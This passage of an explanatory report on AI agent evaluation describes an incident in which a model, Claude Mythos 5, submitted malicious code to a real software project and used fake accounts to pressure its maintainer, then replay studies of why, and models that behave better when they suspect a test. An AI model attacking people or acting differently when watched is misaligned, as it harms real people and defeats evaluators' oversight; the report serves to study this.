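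A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a scenario is staged. If it thinks the people in the scenario are invented, it may decide that attacking them would hurt nobody. A staged test would then overstate how often the model would attack people it believed to be real. In July 2026, a model mistook real people for invented ones and decided that attacking them would hurt nobody.

### Replaying a real incident

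The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

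Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. During a long task, a model's scaffold may replace the record of earlier steps with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

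After about four additions of evidence on average, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked separately whether the attack would harm a real person. But it carried on with the attack in every run, even after 16 additions, though the evidence should have led it to stop. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it usually complied, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

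This is a failure of coherence as well as safety. If asked in a short test whether such an attack was acceptable, Mythos 5 would have given a reassuring answer that did not predict its actions in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check. Six of the seven models they tested showed a similar mismatch between what they said and what they did, though the mismatch depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

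Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

The replays are limited evidence about real use. They all start from one run in which the model was already preparing to attack, so 25 repeats still test only one situation. Agents in the investment simulation tended to copy their own earlier behaviour, and the model may have done something similar here. Because the replays were simulated, a model that doubted the new evidence was right to do so. To see whether the behaviour was more widespread, the researchers built a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models.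 Some of these models also made unauthorised attacks.

### Why newer models behaved better

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, didn't attack in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater suspicion explains the improvement in newer models.

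If training is responsible for the improvement, Opus 5.5 should also behave well when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, but if suspicion is responsible, the improvement may disappear in ordinary work. A lower rate of attacks in the replays fits both explanations, so more replays wouldn't settle the question. Researchers would have to vary how realistic the scenario looks while keeping the temptation the same.

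For some models, even this may not be possible. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested, more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security.

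Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. However, good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is only weak evidence that it will behave well when it doesn't.

### Tests built from records of real use

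Records of real use can partly avoid the problem. With its users' permission, a company can stop recorded sessions just before an important decision and let a new model continue from there with simulated tools. The files, mistakes and half-finished work come from a real job, so there are fewer signs that the situation is staged. The AISI replays worked in much the same way, except that the recorded job was itself a test.

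If the company chooses the sessions at random, it also keeps common and rare situations in their real proportions. It can then estimate how often a model acts harmfully in ordinary use, which it can't do with scenarios written to provoke bad behaviour. But detecting rare harms takes many sessions. If none of 3,000 independent sessions leads to a harmful act, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.1% per session. At a million sessions a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 harmful acts daily.

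The tests become less realistic once the new model starts to act, because a simulator has to generate the replies, and a strange reply can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The earlier part of the session also contains another model's decisions, which the new model might never have made. The records cover only what people trusted older agents to do, so if a company gives a stronger agent access to its bank account for the first time, no earlier session will show how the agent behaves with that access.

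METR is considering several other approaches, including checking a model's internal activity or written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, and having companies track and investigate harmful acts in real use. Investigating real incidents avoids the problem of staging, but it starts only after something has gone wrong and misses incidents nobody notices. AISI discovered the July attacks because its security team saw unusual data leaving its systems.

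### Which predictions have held up?

Test rankings have matched real use most reliably when the models are far apart in ability. In METR's pilot, people did better with the newer and generally stronger model. But a high rank doesn't mean an agent is good enough for a job. In Hong's test, even the two models that lead Epoch AI's capability index fell short of the group's standard for an employee.

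The direction of the trend has held up too. Success on delegated work at OpenAI rose in a year when benchmark scores also rose. The speed is less certain, because most measurements of it come from tasks that a program can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

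Other measurements also provide little evidence about work that is hard to check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited this conclusion to tasks whose results can be verified.

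Absolute success rates on benchmarks have been poor predictors of success rates in real use. Inside OpenAI, agents' success rates ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work, so no single benchmark score could have predicted both. Predictions that an agent is harmless have the weakest support, because harmless behaviour in a staged test may reflect the model's suspicion that it is being tested more than its usual behaviour.

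For most kinds of work, researchers don't yet have the data to test these predictions properly. They would need both benchmark scores and real results for a fair number of agents. With ten agents, an observed correlation of 0.7 between the two would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9.

A company could settle much of the dispute over Naam's ratio with a smaller study. It could draw 100 random tasks from those its staff delegate, recording each one before anyone knows the outcome. An experienced employee, a skilled newcomer and an agent working without help would then each attempt every task. Comparing the two human times would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the project, and counting the tasks neither person could complete would show how many were impossible from the start.
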